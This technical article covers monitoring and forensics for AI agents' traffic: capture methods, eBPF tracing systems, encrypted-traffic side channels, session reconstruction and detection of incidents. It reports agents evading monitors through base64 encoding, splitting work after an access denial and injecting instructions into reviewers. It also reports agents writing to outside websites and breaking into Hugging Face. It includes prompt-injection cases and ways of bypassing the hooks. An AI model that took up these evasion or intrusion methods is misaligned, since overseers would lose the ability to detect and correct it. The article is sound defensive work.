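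The agent's own process exports the TLS keys, so an attacker who controls the agent can stop the export. The packet mirror would still show the connection, so a connection to a model provider for which no key arrives is worth an alert. Passing off false text as the agent's traffic would be harder, because TLS checks every encrypted block for tampering and a wrong key normally produces an error.

Gaps in the packet mirror also affect key export. If the mirror drops the handshake, or starts copying after it, the analysis system can't use the random number to match the connection to its keys. Because agents reuse connections, one missing handshake can make the text of a long run unreadable.

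### Copying the text on the agent's machine

The plaintext of every message is briefly in the agent's memory, and eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, verified programs in the kernel, can copy it. A program that uses OpenSSL, a common TLS library, passes outgoing text to a function called `SSL_write` and gets incoming text from `SSL_read`. An administrator attaches an eBPF program to both functions. When the agent calls `SSL_write`, the kernel runs the eBPF program, which copies the text before OpenSSL encrypts it. For `SSL_read`, the eBPF program must copy the text after the function returns, because the decrypted reply isn't in memory until then.

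Two research systems, *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) and *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), hook these functions to monitor agents. Both also record system calls so that they can link prompts to later actions. The agent needs no new code, settings or certificates. It waits for the few instructions that copy the data but not for any analysis, so the method counts as mirroring, with the host as the capture point.

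The administrator has to hook the TLS library that the agent uses. Bao and colleagues say that adapting AgentLoupe to agent products such as OpenClaw and Claude Code only requires attaching to the correct TLS entry point, but finding that entry point can take work. Many programs have their own copy of the library built into the executable, and programs written in Go normally use Go's own TLS code, which has no `SSL_write`. An update can also move the function or replace the library, and the hook then captures nothing while the agent keeps working normally. A company can detect this by comparing the hooks' output with a packet mirror. If the mirror shows traffic to the model provider but the hooks capture no text, the hook is in the wrong place.

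Long messages may be cut short. The kernel tightly limits eBPF programs, including their stack size (512 bytes), and AgentLoupe caps each captured record at roughly 128 KiB. TLS splits data into records of at most 16 KiB, so the cap presumably applies to the text an agent passes to the library in one call. If an agent passed a 200,000-byte request in one call, AgentLoupe would lose about 69,000 bytes, which could include the newest tool result if the cut falls at the end. AgentLoupe marks such records as truncated. It can still recognise them as model messages because it looks for keywords that OpenAI and Anthropic place near the start.

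This observation point can be bypassed or disabled, although Zheng and colleagues describe their observation points as tamper-proof. The TLS library runs inside the agent's own process, so an attacker who can run code there could use a different TLS library or encrypt the text before passing it to the monitored one. An attacker who gains administrator rights could remove the hooks. The monitoring software also needs enough privilege to read the plaintext of other programs on the machine, including passwords and customer data unrelated to the agent. The company can install it only on machines it administers, so it can't monitor agents that run on a vendor's servers.

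### What the hooks cost

Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on one Linux server with and without AgentSight. The agent explored a code repository, wrote scripts, and compiled a repository, doing each task three times. Bao and colleagues ran three similar tasks five times each, using a newer version of Claude Code on another machine. They also reran AgentSight on their machine and tested AgentLoupe with only its capture part switched on. The table shows the extra time each task took.

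| Task | AgentSight, original test | AgentSight, rerun | AgentLoupe, capture only | AgentLoupe, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |
| Mean | 2.9% | 2.9% | 1.5% | 6.7% |

AgentLoupe has more overhead than its capture-only version because it labels files, processes and network connections to trace later effects. A company that only wants the text of the messages doesn't need these labels. Its overhead may be even lower than the capture-only figures, because those include more than the TLS hooks.

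The figure for compiling is negative because the agent finished in 22.97 seconds with capture and 23.00 without. Capture can't have made it faster, so the difference is noise. Neither paper reports how much the runs varied, and an agent's running time changes whenever the model writes a longer reply or takes another turn. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that on longer tasks such differences are much larger than the overhead. The figures support a delay of a few per cent for a coding agent, but they are too noisy to rank the two systems.

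Each team measured completion time for one agent product on one machine, so a server that runs fifty agents could behave differently. Zheng and colleagues claim that hooks are more efficient than packet capture or a proxy, but they tested neither alternative. Bernosky says Qpoint's own eBPF tool adds "virtually no latency", but he gives no measurement.

### What encrypted traffic reveals without decryption

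TLS hides a message's text but barely changes its length. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) explains that with modern ciphers, the ciphertext is as long as the plaintext plus a constant. Many providers stream a reply as the model writes it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so packet sizes reflect the lengths of the tokens, and the gaps between packets reflect how fast the model writes. Several teams have studied what an eavesdropper could learn from these sizes and gaps. A company that mirrors encrypted packets has the same data, so the results also show what the company could learn without decrypting the traffic.

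Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, trained language models to guess the text of a chatbot's replies from the token lengths. The abstract reports accurate reconstruction of 29% of replies and correct inference of the topic of 55%, but these figures cover only the first segment of each reply, roughly its opening sentence. Over whole replies, the shares fall to 5.5% and 38%. The test used 10,000 English replies from GPT-4, with token lengths taken from the text itself. The team then demonstrated the attack on captured traffic. The method assumes the provider adds no padding.

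The standard for a correct topic was also low. Weiss and colleagues counted a guess as successful when its similarity to the original passed a threshold they chose subjectively. One of their successes pairs a sentence about foods for mental focus and productivity with one about foods for weight loss and inflammation. Such a match may be enough to show a breach of privacy, but an investigator who relied on it would get the subject wrong.

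McDonald and Bar Or asked the narrower question of whether a classifier could pick out conversations about one topic. They sent 28 models 100 phrasings of a question about the legality of money laundering, each many times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions, and recorded the encrypted replies. They scored each classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97% (they report 98%, but some of the 17 are slightly lower in their results). The lowest score was 71%, for one of Amazon's models.

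McDonald and Bar Or project that, when about one conversation in 10,000 is on a target topic, a classifier could find 5–20% of those conversations for 17 models with no false alarms. They had at most 11,716 unrelated conversations to test this on. Even if they tested on all of them and saw no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 in 11,716 (the usual 95% limit), or 2.6 per 10,000. At that rate, a classifier that finds a fifth of the target conversations would raise about 13 false alarms for every correct one. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projection conservatively. Monitoring an agent for rare misconduct raises the same difficulty, because nearly all of its traffic is innocent.

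All these results date from before several providers introduced defences. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had all deployed fixes by November 2025. In a test on one model that Microsoft hosts, padding of random length lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or think this probably removes the practical risk from current techniques. *NetEcho* (2025), however, reports that countermeasures in seven deployments failed to stop leakage, and that its method recovered conversations with an average success rate of 95%. As with Weiss and colleagues, that rate depends on what counts as a success. A company that uses such classifiers might have to retrain them whenever a provider changes how it pads or groups tokens.

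*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of these studies that concerns agents. It presents AgentPrint, a system designed to recognise which of 50 popular GPTs, the customised assistants in OpenAI's store, a person is using. AgentPrint divides the traffic into 1,800 time slices and counts the packets and bytes in each direction. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.866 when the user could choose only from those 50 and the system had all of the browser's traffic. The score was 0.812 when the system had only the traffic to ChatGPT and the user could also choose other assistants. AgentPrint could also distinguish five kinds of behaviour, such as generating an image and calling an outside service. Its F1 score for this is 0.924 in the paper's main text and 0.889 in the appendix.

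Zhang and colleagues tested AgentPrint under favourable conditions. They wrote prompts to trigger each assistant's main function, discarded short replies that used no tools, and assumed that a user talks to one assistant at a time. They recorded traffic between a browser and ChatGPT, while the tools ran behind OpenAI's servers. A company that mirrors its own agent's traffic would instead capture the agent's connections to the model and to each tool. Those connections might be easier to recognise because each tool server has its own address, but the researchers did not test this.

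A mirrored copy is probably good enough for this kind of analysis. Zhang and Moore measured that port mirroring alters packet timing, but McDonald and Bar Or found that packet sizes alone were sufficient for most models. The larger problem is that the results are of little use to a company that runs the agent itself, because it already knows which agent and model it has. It needs to know what the agent wrote and to whom, and a likely topic can't establish whether message 7 contained the customer's record.

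Simple measurements are more useful here than trained classifiers. If the support agent normally sends a few kilobytes to the mail tool, a 50-megabyte upload to an unfamiliar address stands out even when the traffic is encrypted. Repeated failed connections to internal machines also stand out. Neither proves misconduct, but an analyst can use both to decide where to look for plaintext from another capture point.

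## Rebuilding an agent's session from copied messages

Once a company can read the copied traffic, it has a mix of requests and replies from many runs, some in fragments and most full of repeated text. To find out what one agent did, software has to join the fragments, extract the tool calls, remove the repetition, sort the calls into sessions, identify who was behind each one and put the calls in order. A mistake at any step can lead the software to attribute an action to the wrong run.

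### From fragments to tool calls

A gateway log may need little reassembly, because the gateway handles whole messages. A collector that receives mirrored packets first sorts them by TCP sequence number and decrypts them, then undoes the packaging that HTTP adds. AgentLoupe, which copies text on the agent's machine, also has to undo the HTTP packaging. According to Bao and colleagues, it removes the markers that split a long HTTP body into chunks, decompresses the body, and joins the small events of a streamed reply into one message. If several exchanges share a connection, as HTTP/2 allows, the collector also has to separate them by stream number.

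A provider may stream a tool call's arguments in pieces. In message 6 of the support run, one event might contain `{"to": "an`, the next `na@exam` and a third `ple.com"`. None of these is valid JSON, so the parser reads the arguments only when the call is complete. One reply can contain several calls, so the parser collects the pieces of each call separately. If the stream breaks off, the parser should keep the partial call and mark it as incomplete. The agent probably never ran the call, but an investigator may still want to know what the model was writing.

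Providers format tool calls differently, so the parser converts every call to one form, with the tool's name, the arguments and an identifier that links the call to its result. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives an example in which a model is asked about the weather in Paris, calls `get_weather` and receives the result "rainy, 57°F". The call and the result have the same identifier, except for a stray space before the result's copy. Software that required an exact match would treat the call as unanswered.

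The identifier covers only the model's side of the run. An MCP request has its own number, chosen by the client, and normally doesn't include the model's identifier. Software compares the tool's name, the arguments and the times to establish that message 7 carried out the call in message 6. This works well unless an agent retries a failed call, which produces two identical requests in quick succession. If the agent fills in MCP's trace fields, the collector can read them from the copied request and use them for matching instead.

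### Removing the repetition

Suppose a run has 50 turns and each adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation. If the agent resends the whole conversation every time, the first request carries 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the last 100,000. The 50 requests together carry 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,000 × 1,275 = 2.55 million tokens. Only 100,000 of these are new, so about 96% of the text is repetition. In general, the requests in a run of *n* equal turns carry (*n* + 1)/2 times as much text as the conversation itself.

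Hashing removes the repetition without losing any information. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length. The same text always produces the same value, and with a function such as SHA-256, two different texts practically never do. The collector hashes each item in a request and stores the request as a list of these 32-byte hashes. It stores an item's text only when the hash is new, and software can later use the hashes to look up the texts and rebuild the request. In the support run, messages 1, 5 and 9 contain three, five and seven items, each starting with the instructions, the tool list and the ticket. The collector stores only seven texts for these 15 items.

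At roughly four bytes per token, the requests in the 50-turn run take up 10.2 megabytes, and the new text takes up 0.4 megabytes. If each turn adds two items, the lists contain 2,550 hashes, which take up another 0.08 megabytes. The collector therefore stores less than a twentieth of the original volume.

Snowflake, a data-platform company that sells storage for agent records, reports that some teams expect to have to sample or discard data as volumes grow, which leaves gaps in later investigations. These teams should remove repeated data first, because that reduces the volume without losing information.

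Small changes can make the method fail. If an agent writes the current time into its standing instructions, that item gets a new hash in every request even though nothing important has changed. The same happens if the agent's software writes JSON fields in a different order each time. The collector may therefore need to put the text into a standard form before comparing it.

### Recovering replies from later requests

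When a proxy mirrors only requests, the collector can still recover every model reply except the last, because later requests repeat the earlier conversation. In the 50-turn run, it recovers 49 of the 50 replies. If the user continues the conversation later, the next request supplies the missing reply.

The collector recovers the agent's version of each reply, which the agent's code may have trimmed or altered. Token counts and the reply's identifier are usually missing, as are replies the agent discarded, for instance because they were malformed and the agent asked the model again.

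When an agent cuts or summarises its history, a collector that has every request loses little, because each reply was already in the request that followed it. The exception is an agent that condenses its most recent steps before sending the next request, since it never sends those steps in full. If the mirror dropped a request, later requests can't fill the gap once the agent has removed that history. A company that saved space by storing only each run's final request would have little besides the summary.

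Recovery fails almost completely when the provider stores the conversation. OpenTelemetry notes that AWS's Bedrock agent sessions work this way. In that setup, message 5 of the support run would contain the customer's record but not the tool call that requested it, so the company would need to capture the replies too or get the conversation from the provider.

### Grouping calls into sessions

The simplest way to group calls is by a run identifier like the one session sampling needs. OpenTelemetry has a field for this, `gen_ai.conversation.id`, but requires it only when an identifier is available.

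Even systems that record identifiers may store them where they are hard to use. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, an issue report for Drupal, a widely used website-building system, describes events that contain everything needed to link a user's conversation to an agent and its sub-agents. But the identifiers are in a list of free-form tags, where one prefix marks the conversation, another the agent's run, and a third the run that called it. Software that groups the events has to know these prefixes, and would fail if a developer renamed one.

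Without an identifier, the collector can group requests by the conversation history they repeat. It computes a running hash over the items in each request, *h*ₖ = H(*h*ₖ₋₁, *m*ₖ), where *m*ₖ is the text of item *k* and *h*ₖ₋₁ is the hash for everything before it. Each hash therefore represents the whole conversation up to that item. If a new request begins with the entire conversation from an earlier one, one of its hashes matches the earlier request's final hash, and the two probably belong to the same run. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or know about the grouping.

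Software has to match requests on more than the standing instructions and tool list, which are the same in every run of the support agent. Two runs on identical tickets look the same until the model's replies differ. When two requests continue the same conversation in different ways, the agent has probably retried a step or is trying two approaches in parallel. When a summary replaces earlier messages, the next request starts with new text and no longer matches the one before it. If a model wrote the summary, software can reconnect the two parts of the session by finding the summary in an earlier reply.

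Sub-agents need a different approach because each starts its own conversation. The parent agent usually passes on the task in a tool call, and the same text appears near the start of the sub-agent's first request, so software can use that text to link the two conversations.

An attack can also extend beyond one session. The logging draft *Security Event Framework for AI Systems* (Iqbal, 2025; also known as *AI Security Events*) describes an agent that collects customer data through tool calls over three days. No single call gets anything sensitive, but the analysis the agent then writes reveals confidential information. An analyst would have to search across several sessions by user, agent or data source, so the draft has separate fields for a conversation, a user's session with an agent, and a chain of cooperating agents.

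### Attaching a user, an agent and a credential

In the support run, the database accepts message 3 because it comes from the agent's service account. A customer's ticket prompted the lookup, and an employee set up the agent. An investigator may need to know all of this, but the copied message is likely to identify only the account.

Packet addresses identify only a machine, which may run many agents. A gateway can identify the caller by its credential, but agents that share a key will look like one agent. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes a gateway that records the identity behind each tool call and whether the call succeeded, failed or violated a policy. But in the article's example, the agent's name comes from a header in the client's configuration file, so anyone who can edit the file can change the name. Giving each agent its own key and deriving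 the name from that key is safer. The log should contain an identifier for the key, not the key itself, because anyone who could read the key could use it.

Iqbal includes a field called `authentication_method`, which records how the system established an identity. An investigator can use it to tell a verified login from a name that the client merely supplied.

The draft also shows why supplied names are unreliable. Iqbal examined 28 minutes of proxy logs from one company and attributed 57 of 525 network sessions to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The User-Agent header is supposed to name the client software, but in some of Cursor's requests it described an ordinary web browser. Iqbal recognised the editor by combining several signs and claims an accuracy above 95%. But the test covers only one product over a short period, and the draft doesn't report testing the same signs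 on separate traffic. One sign, four calls within a second, is also weak. Iqbal argues that a person using a browser can't produce it, but an ordinary web page can easily make that many calls while it loads.

Iqbal also lists User-Agent headers and URLs among the details available without decryption. But HTTPS normally encrypts the header and the URL's path, so a company would have to decrypt the traffic to use them.

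### Putting events in order

The order of events can change what an investigator concludes. A customer record lookup was probably routine if the support agent made it before reading a hidden instruction, but it may be part of an attack if the agent made it afterward.

Timestamps alone may not show the order of events, because the clocks of a gateway and a tool server can differ by more than the time between two events. In the log that Iqbal analysed, the four calls within one second have the same timestamp, so the log doesn't show which came first. Bao and colleagues faced a similar problem on a single machine, because AgentLoupe delivers message text and system events through separate buffers and has to restore the order between them.

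The messages provide better evidence of their order. A result must come after its call, and a request must come after any reply it repeats. OpenTelemetry requires recording software to list messages in the order the agent sent them to the model, and Iqbal's draft adds a sequence number within each session. When a reply contains two tool calls, their order does not show which ran first, so the collector has to compare when the tool servers received them.

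### Common field names

If every team invents its own names for these details, an analyst can't search several agents' records with one query. OpenTelemetry's conventions provide common names for describing how an agent worked. Iqbal's draft provides them for security events, which it divides into discovering an agent, assessing its risk, accessing data, enforcing a policy, and tracing how data changed and spread.

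| What the record needs | OpenTelemetry field | Field in the security draft |
|---|---|---|
| Session | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | `correlation_id` |
| Agent | `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.name` | `agent_id` |
| User | No agent field | `user_id` |
| How the system established the identity | No agent field | `authentication_method` |
| Order | Position in the message list | `timestamp`, `event_sequence` |
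| Text of the messages | `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages`; off by default | None |
| Certainty of a finding | No agent field | `confidence` |

Neither set is enough for threat hunting by default. OpenTelemetry makes the text of messages optional because it is likely to contain personal data, and Iqbal advises implementers to record details about a conversation without its content. A company that wants to search for hidden instructions has to store the text and restrict who can read it. Iqbal's `confidence` field would also be useful for rating the links between records, since a link based on a shared identifier is more reliable than one that software inferred because two events happened close together.

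Both sets are also unsettled. OpenTelemetry moved its conventions for generative AI to a separate repository in June 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article for a gateway vendor, reports that the repository still labelled them "Development" and had no official release on 21 August 2026. Iqbal's draft has less standing because it is an Internet-Draft, a working document that lapses after six months unless its author renews or replaces it. The December 2025 version expired on 25 June 2026.

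Greptime (2026), a database vendor, reports that version 1.37 of the conventions replaced the field name `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry says existing recording software should not switch to new names by default, so a company may receive both names at once, and a query that uses only one will miss some records. Storing the version of the conventions with each record lets the company translate between names later.

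The same version changed how the conventions represent chat history. Earlier versions used a separate event for each message, which Greptime says produced a large number of hard-to-query events in long conversations. If software wrote one event for every item in every request, the 50-turn run would produce 2,550 events to describe 100 items.

An agent may also fill in only some of the fields. Honeycomb, a monitoring vendor, says Claude Code's telemetry includes the conversation and tool-call identifiers but not the agent's name or token usage. Someone has to map each agent framework's operations to the conventions and update the mapping as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) says this takes substantial engineering time for each framework, and describes a test in which AI agents do much of the work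 and engineers review it.

A company that copies traffic can avoid some of that work by producing the records itself. OpenTelemetry's eBPF tool creates records from outside the application, and OpenTelemetry lists support for MCP and for traffic to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's Gemini and AWS Bedrock. The tool reached version 1.0.0 in October 2026 (OpenTelemetry, 2026). That release makes the tool stable but does not change the status of the generative-AI conventions.

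### From what the model asked for to what the computer did

Copies of the support agent's tool traffic show what reached the database and mail tools. A coding agent is harder to follow because it often runs commands on its own machine. A single command to build a project can start dozens of programs that read files and open network connections, yet the tool returns only what the command printed. The operating system can log the missing events, but its logs don't show which of the model's requests caused them.

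AgentSight, which copies message text with eBPF, also records when programs start, open files and connect to the network. Zheng and colleagues use three kinds of link to connect these events to the model's replies:

- **Process ancestry.** Whenever one program starts another, AgentSight records the relationship. This produces a family tree that begins with the agent, and AgentSight discards events from programs outside it.
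- **Closeness in time.** AgentSight associates an event with a model reply if it happens within a short window after the reply, between 100 and 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching arguments.** AgentSight looks for file names, web addresses and commands from the reply in the system events that follow.

Ancestry shows that an agent started a program, but not which of the agent's 50 model replies led to it. The time window misses most of a build that takes several minutes, and it can't separate two replies that arrive almost together. Matching arguments can fail when a command constructs a file name as it runs, and it can link unrelated events that mention the same common name. Zheng and colleagues call the process "heuristic linking", which is more accurate than their claim elsewhere in the paper that the three links together "definitively establish causal relationships".

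In a test of AgentSight, a coding agent was asked to download and build a software project. The project's documentation led the agent to a web page with a hidden instruction, and the agent then sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37. A second language model reviewed the merged events and gave the run a high attack score, with the explanation that the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal.

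The result shows that AgentSight can follow an attack from the web page to the final network connection. It is weaker evidence that AgentSight can detect attacks, because the researchers planted this one themselves and report no harmless builds for comparison. Ordinary builds also download files and contact outside servers, so a model that flagged every such build would have passed this test. The researchers also do not report what information AgentSight lost when it merged the events.

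Two other tests concerned performance. In one, an agent kept repeating a web search with the wrong arguments, and the reviewing model detected the loop. Copied messages would probably have been enough to find it, since the agent sent each error back to its model. In the other, six coding agents worked on one project and sometimes had to wait for a file that another agent had locked. The system events were more useful in this test because messages alone might not have revealed the locks. But AgentSight still had 3,153 events after merging, compared with 37 in the attack test, and that is too many for a person to read comfortably.

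### Labels that follow files and connections

Bao and colleagues object that AgentSight's links fail when an action happens later in an unrelated program. Suppose an attacker persuades an agent to create a scheduled task, which the operating system's scheduler runs an hour later. AgentSight's filter discards the event because the scheduler isn't a descendant of the agent, and the delay is also far longer than the time window. Even if AgentSight kept the event, a matching file name would only suggest that the agent had written the file that the scheduler ran.

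AgentLoupe instead labels the programs and files that the agent uses. When it recognises a new prompt, it assigns a numbered label to the part of the program that sent the prompt. Any program that the agent then starts inherits the label. If a labelled program writes a file, AgentLoupe records the label for that file, and another program that opens or runs the file receives the label. Labels pass between programs over network connections in a similar way. AgentLoupe can therefore trace the scheduled task back to the conversation in which the agent created it, however much time has passed.

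Without limits, labels could spread to most of the machine. If a labelled program wrote to a shared log file, every program that later opened the log would receive the label. AgentLoupe reduces this by starting a new label with each independent prompt and recording a link to the old one. It also stops an older label from replacing a newer one and blocks labels from other sessions. It records each blocked transfer so that an analyst can still follow the connection.

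Users can make labels expire to reduce noise, but an expiry time shorter than an attacker's delay would remove the link that AgentLoupe is meant to preserve. The labels are also stored in eBPF maps, which are normally held in memory, so a restart would presumably erase them unless other software had saved them.

In the first of two case studies by Bao and colleagues, an agent created a scheduled task that later opened a remote-control connection. AgentLoupe recorded 165 log entries across five exchanges with the model and linked the user's request to the script, the scheduler and the connection. A reviewing model gave the run a threat level of 5 with a confidence of 0.95.

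In the second case study, an agent wrote a harmful instruction into a file that agents read for guidance. In a later session, an agent read the file and ran a harmless test command in response to an ordinary request. AgentLoupe recorded 126 log entries, again across five exchanges, and used the file's label to connect the two sessions. The reviewing model again gave a threat level of 5, with a confidence of 0.90.

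Bao and colleagues conclude from AgentSight's design that it can't trace either attack, but they leave a direct comparison on such attacks to future work. Their argument about the scheduled task is still convincing, because AgentSight's paper describes a filter that keeps only the agent and its descendants. In the second attack, AgentSight could record both sessions, and someone searching its records for the file's name might connect them by hand.

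Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often AgentLoupe adds a label it shouldn't or misses one it should add. They still conclude that it "reliably" traces such attacks, but two case studies aren't enough evidence for that. To measure these errors, researchers would need runs in which they already know the cause of every event, including many runs without an attack.

Until someone does this, an investigator should check a label against the messages. If a label connects a scheduled script to a particular exchange, the model's tool call in that exchange will often contain the script's text or the command that downloaded it. If it contains neither, the label may have spread from an unrelated file.

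## Finding incidents in recorded traffic

After a year of copying traffic, a company may have a million rebuilt sessions, and perhaps ten of them contain something it urgently needs to know. It can look for those ten using counts, fixed rules, searches for a newly learned warning sign, or a language model that reads whole sessions. Each method generally takes more resources than the one before. Software can count messages and check rules with very little computation, a search takes an analyst's time, and a model has to process all the text it reads.

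### Counts and baselines

For each agent, a dashboard might show the number of calls to each tool, the bytes sent to each destination and the share of calls that fail. Software compares each day's figure with a baseline, usually the average and spread of the preceding weeks. If the support agent normally sends about 400 e-mails a day, give or take 20, this comparison would flag a day with 1,000 but miss a single e-mail that carried a customer's record to a stranger.

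Counting first occurrences works better for single events, such as an agent's first contact with a particular server. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A count of edits to the wiki would have revealed the problem without anyone needing to understand the posts, and so would a list of websites the agents were writing to for the first time.

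Dashboards produce false alarms because they compare so many numbers. A company that tracks 50 counts for each of 100 agents makes 5,000 comparisons a day. If it raises an alarm whenever a count is more than three standard deviations from its average, and the counts follow a normal distribution, chance alone will produce about 13 alarms a day. Real traffic has more extreme days than a normal distribution, so the number would probably be higher. It makes sense to set alarms on a few counts and keep the rest for investigations.

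### Fixed rules

A rule describes suspicious traffic in advance. One rule might flag any e-mail that contains a customer's record and goes to someone other than that customer, and another might flag calls to tools that the company hasn't approved. A rule always gives the same result for the same traffic, and an analyst can see exactly why it flagged something.

Rules that search for decoys work particularly well. If the company adds an invented customer to its database, no real ticket will concern her, so any message that contains her name is worth reviewing. OpenAI lists "deception-based tripwires" among the signals it is adding to its research systems.

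Rules that search for particular words fail when the words change. *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a short post by an OpenAI employee, reports that some agents tried to get around monitors by encoding commands in base64, which rewrites data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A collector can decode base64 before it applies the rules, but it can't recover the original words from text that an agent has encrypted or paraphrased.

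### A search for a malicious tool server

Suppose a security firm announces today that a currency-conversion tool server has been adding hidden instructions to its results since early last month. The company's agents may have used it. No rule covered the server at the time because nobody knew about the hidden instructions, so the analyst has to search the stored sessions.

| What the analyst needs to know | Stored fields | What a narrow search can miss |
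|---|---|---|
| Which agents contacted the server | Destination name and address, time, agent, session, credential identifier | Calls that bypassed the gateway, or an earlier address of the same server |
| What they sent | Tool name, arguments, the kind of credential in the request | Customer data inside an ordinary-looking argument |
| What they received | The server's tool list and descriptions, every result, a hash of each item | Hostile text in a tool's description, which an agent reads without calling the tool |
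| What they did next | Later model replies, tool requests and results, in order | Effects in another session or after a long delay |

The analyst first searches the gateway log and the packet mirror records for the server's name and address. This might find 212 sessions, including 181 in which the agent only fetched the server's list of tools and 31 in which it also called a tool. The analyst can't exclude the 181 yet, because the model usually receives the tool descriptions in that list with every request. The analyst reads the stored descriptions, finds them harmless, and moves on to the tool results.

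The stored results show what the server sent this company last month. Contacting the server now may not reveal this, because its operator may have removed the instructions after the announcement or sent them only to some callers. If the hostile results are identical, the analyst can search for their hash. If each contains a different exchange rate, their hashes differ, so it is better to search for a distinctive phrase from the hidden instruction. Suppose 12 of the 31 sessions contain the phrase.

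An agent that receives a hostile instruction may not follow it, so for each of the 12 sessions the analyst lists the tool calls made after the hostile result arrived and compares them with the calls the same agent makes on similar tasks. In ten sessions the agent finished its work normally. In the other two it sent an e-mail to an address that no agent at the company had used before. The model's reply shows only that the model requested the e-mail, so the analyst also checks the request to the mail tool and the tool's response to confirm that it was sent. If the agent ran commands on its own machine, the analyst needs records that link the model's replies to the system's actions, like those that AgentSight and AgentLoupe collect.

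The analyst then searches all sessions for the unfamiliar e-mail address and finds it in a third session, whose agent never contacted the currency server. That agent had read a shared note written by one of the first two agents. The analyst searches for the note as well, and continues until a search turns up nothing new.

The company should replace any credential that its agents sent to the server, even in sessions where the agent ignored the instruction, because the server's operator has seen the credential. What else the analyst can establish depends on retention and sampling decisions made months earlier. A company that keeps connection records for 90 days but message bodies for only 14 could identify the 212 sessions but not see what most of them received. If it had sampled one session in ten, it could expect to have about 21 of the 212, and quite possibly neither of the two that sent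 the e-mail.

The same kind of matching connected two companies' investigations in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left in an account on an outside service, and contacted the company. During its own investigation, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found the same account and the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers, but neither company's records had been enough to connect the two cases.

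### A language model as reviewer

A language model can look for misconduct that nobody has turned into a rule or a search term. It receives the session in order, the agent's instructions, and a description of the conduct to look for, and returns a category, a severity and an explanation. It should also return the numbers of the messages it relied on, so that a person can check the finding without rereading the whole session.

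Reviewing whole sessions matters because steps that look harmless individually can be harmful together. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes an agent at OpenAI that got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It split the work into small steps so that none looked obviously problematic, and later switched to an approach that complied with the restrictions. A reviewer judging each message separately could easily have passed them all. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company added monitoring of whole courses of action after a long-running model failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured.

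A user's reaction can also point to a problem. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to detect and diagnose previously unknown faults from how users respond. A user who writes "I didn't ask you to delete that" has flagged an error that might otherwise look like an ordinary tool call. Copied model traffic usually includes such replies. This method works less well for agents that run without a user, and users are unlikely to complain about a leak they can't see.

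Reviewing all the traffic is affordable only if the collector first removes the repeated text. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, one review of a 100,000-token conversation, like the 50-turn run described earlier, costs 10 cents. A million such reviews cost $100,000, and reviewing the raw requests instead would cost about 25 times as much. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports a 20% increase in computing during development, but that figure is second-hand and concerns a company that trains its own models, so it is a poor guide to the cost of reviewing a business's agents.

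The recorded traffic can also mislead the reviewer. If a web page contained an instruction that took over the agent, the reviewer reads the same instruction. Agents might also try to inject instructions into the monitor, according to an OpenAI employee's account of the company's monitoring. Software can mark the recorded text as evidence and tell the reviewer not to follow any instructions in it, which should reduce the risk but can't rule it out.

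Safety filters stop some hosted models from analysing attacks. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, Hugging Face's responders tried to analyse the attack on their company with hosted commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked them. The filters could not tell an investigator studying an attack from someone building one. Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, which it could run on its own infrastructure. Models were evidently still useful for the investigation, because Scientific American reports that Hugging Face called its own AI integral to detecting and investigating the breach. A company that plans to review traffic with a hosted model should test it on real attack logs before it needs an answer quickly.

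### Ten bad sessions in a million

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when misconduct is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000,000 sessions are bad, and the detector catches 90% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. It flags 0.9 × 10 = 9 bad sessions and 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000 good ones. An analyst who opens a flagged session has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a real incident.

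More generally, if a share *p* of sessions is bad, the detector catches a share *s* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then the share of alarms that are real is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* at one in 100,000, raising *s* from 90% to 100% barely increases the share of alarms that are real. Lowering *f* can increase it far more. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one good session in 110,000.

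A second detector can check what the first one flagged. If it has the same two rates and its errors are independent of the first detector's, it keeps about 8 of the 9 bad sessions and 100 of the 10,000 good ones.

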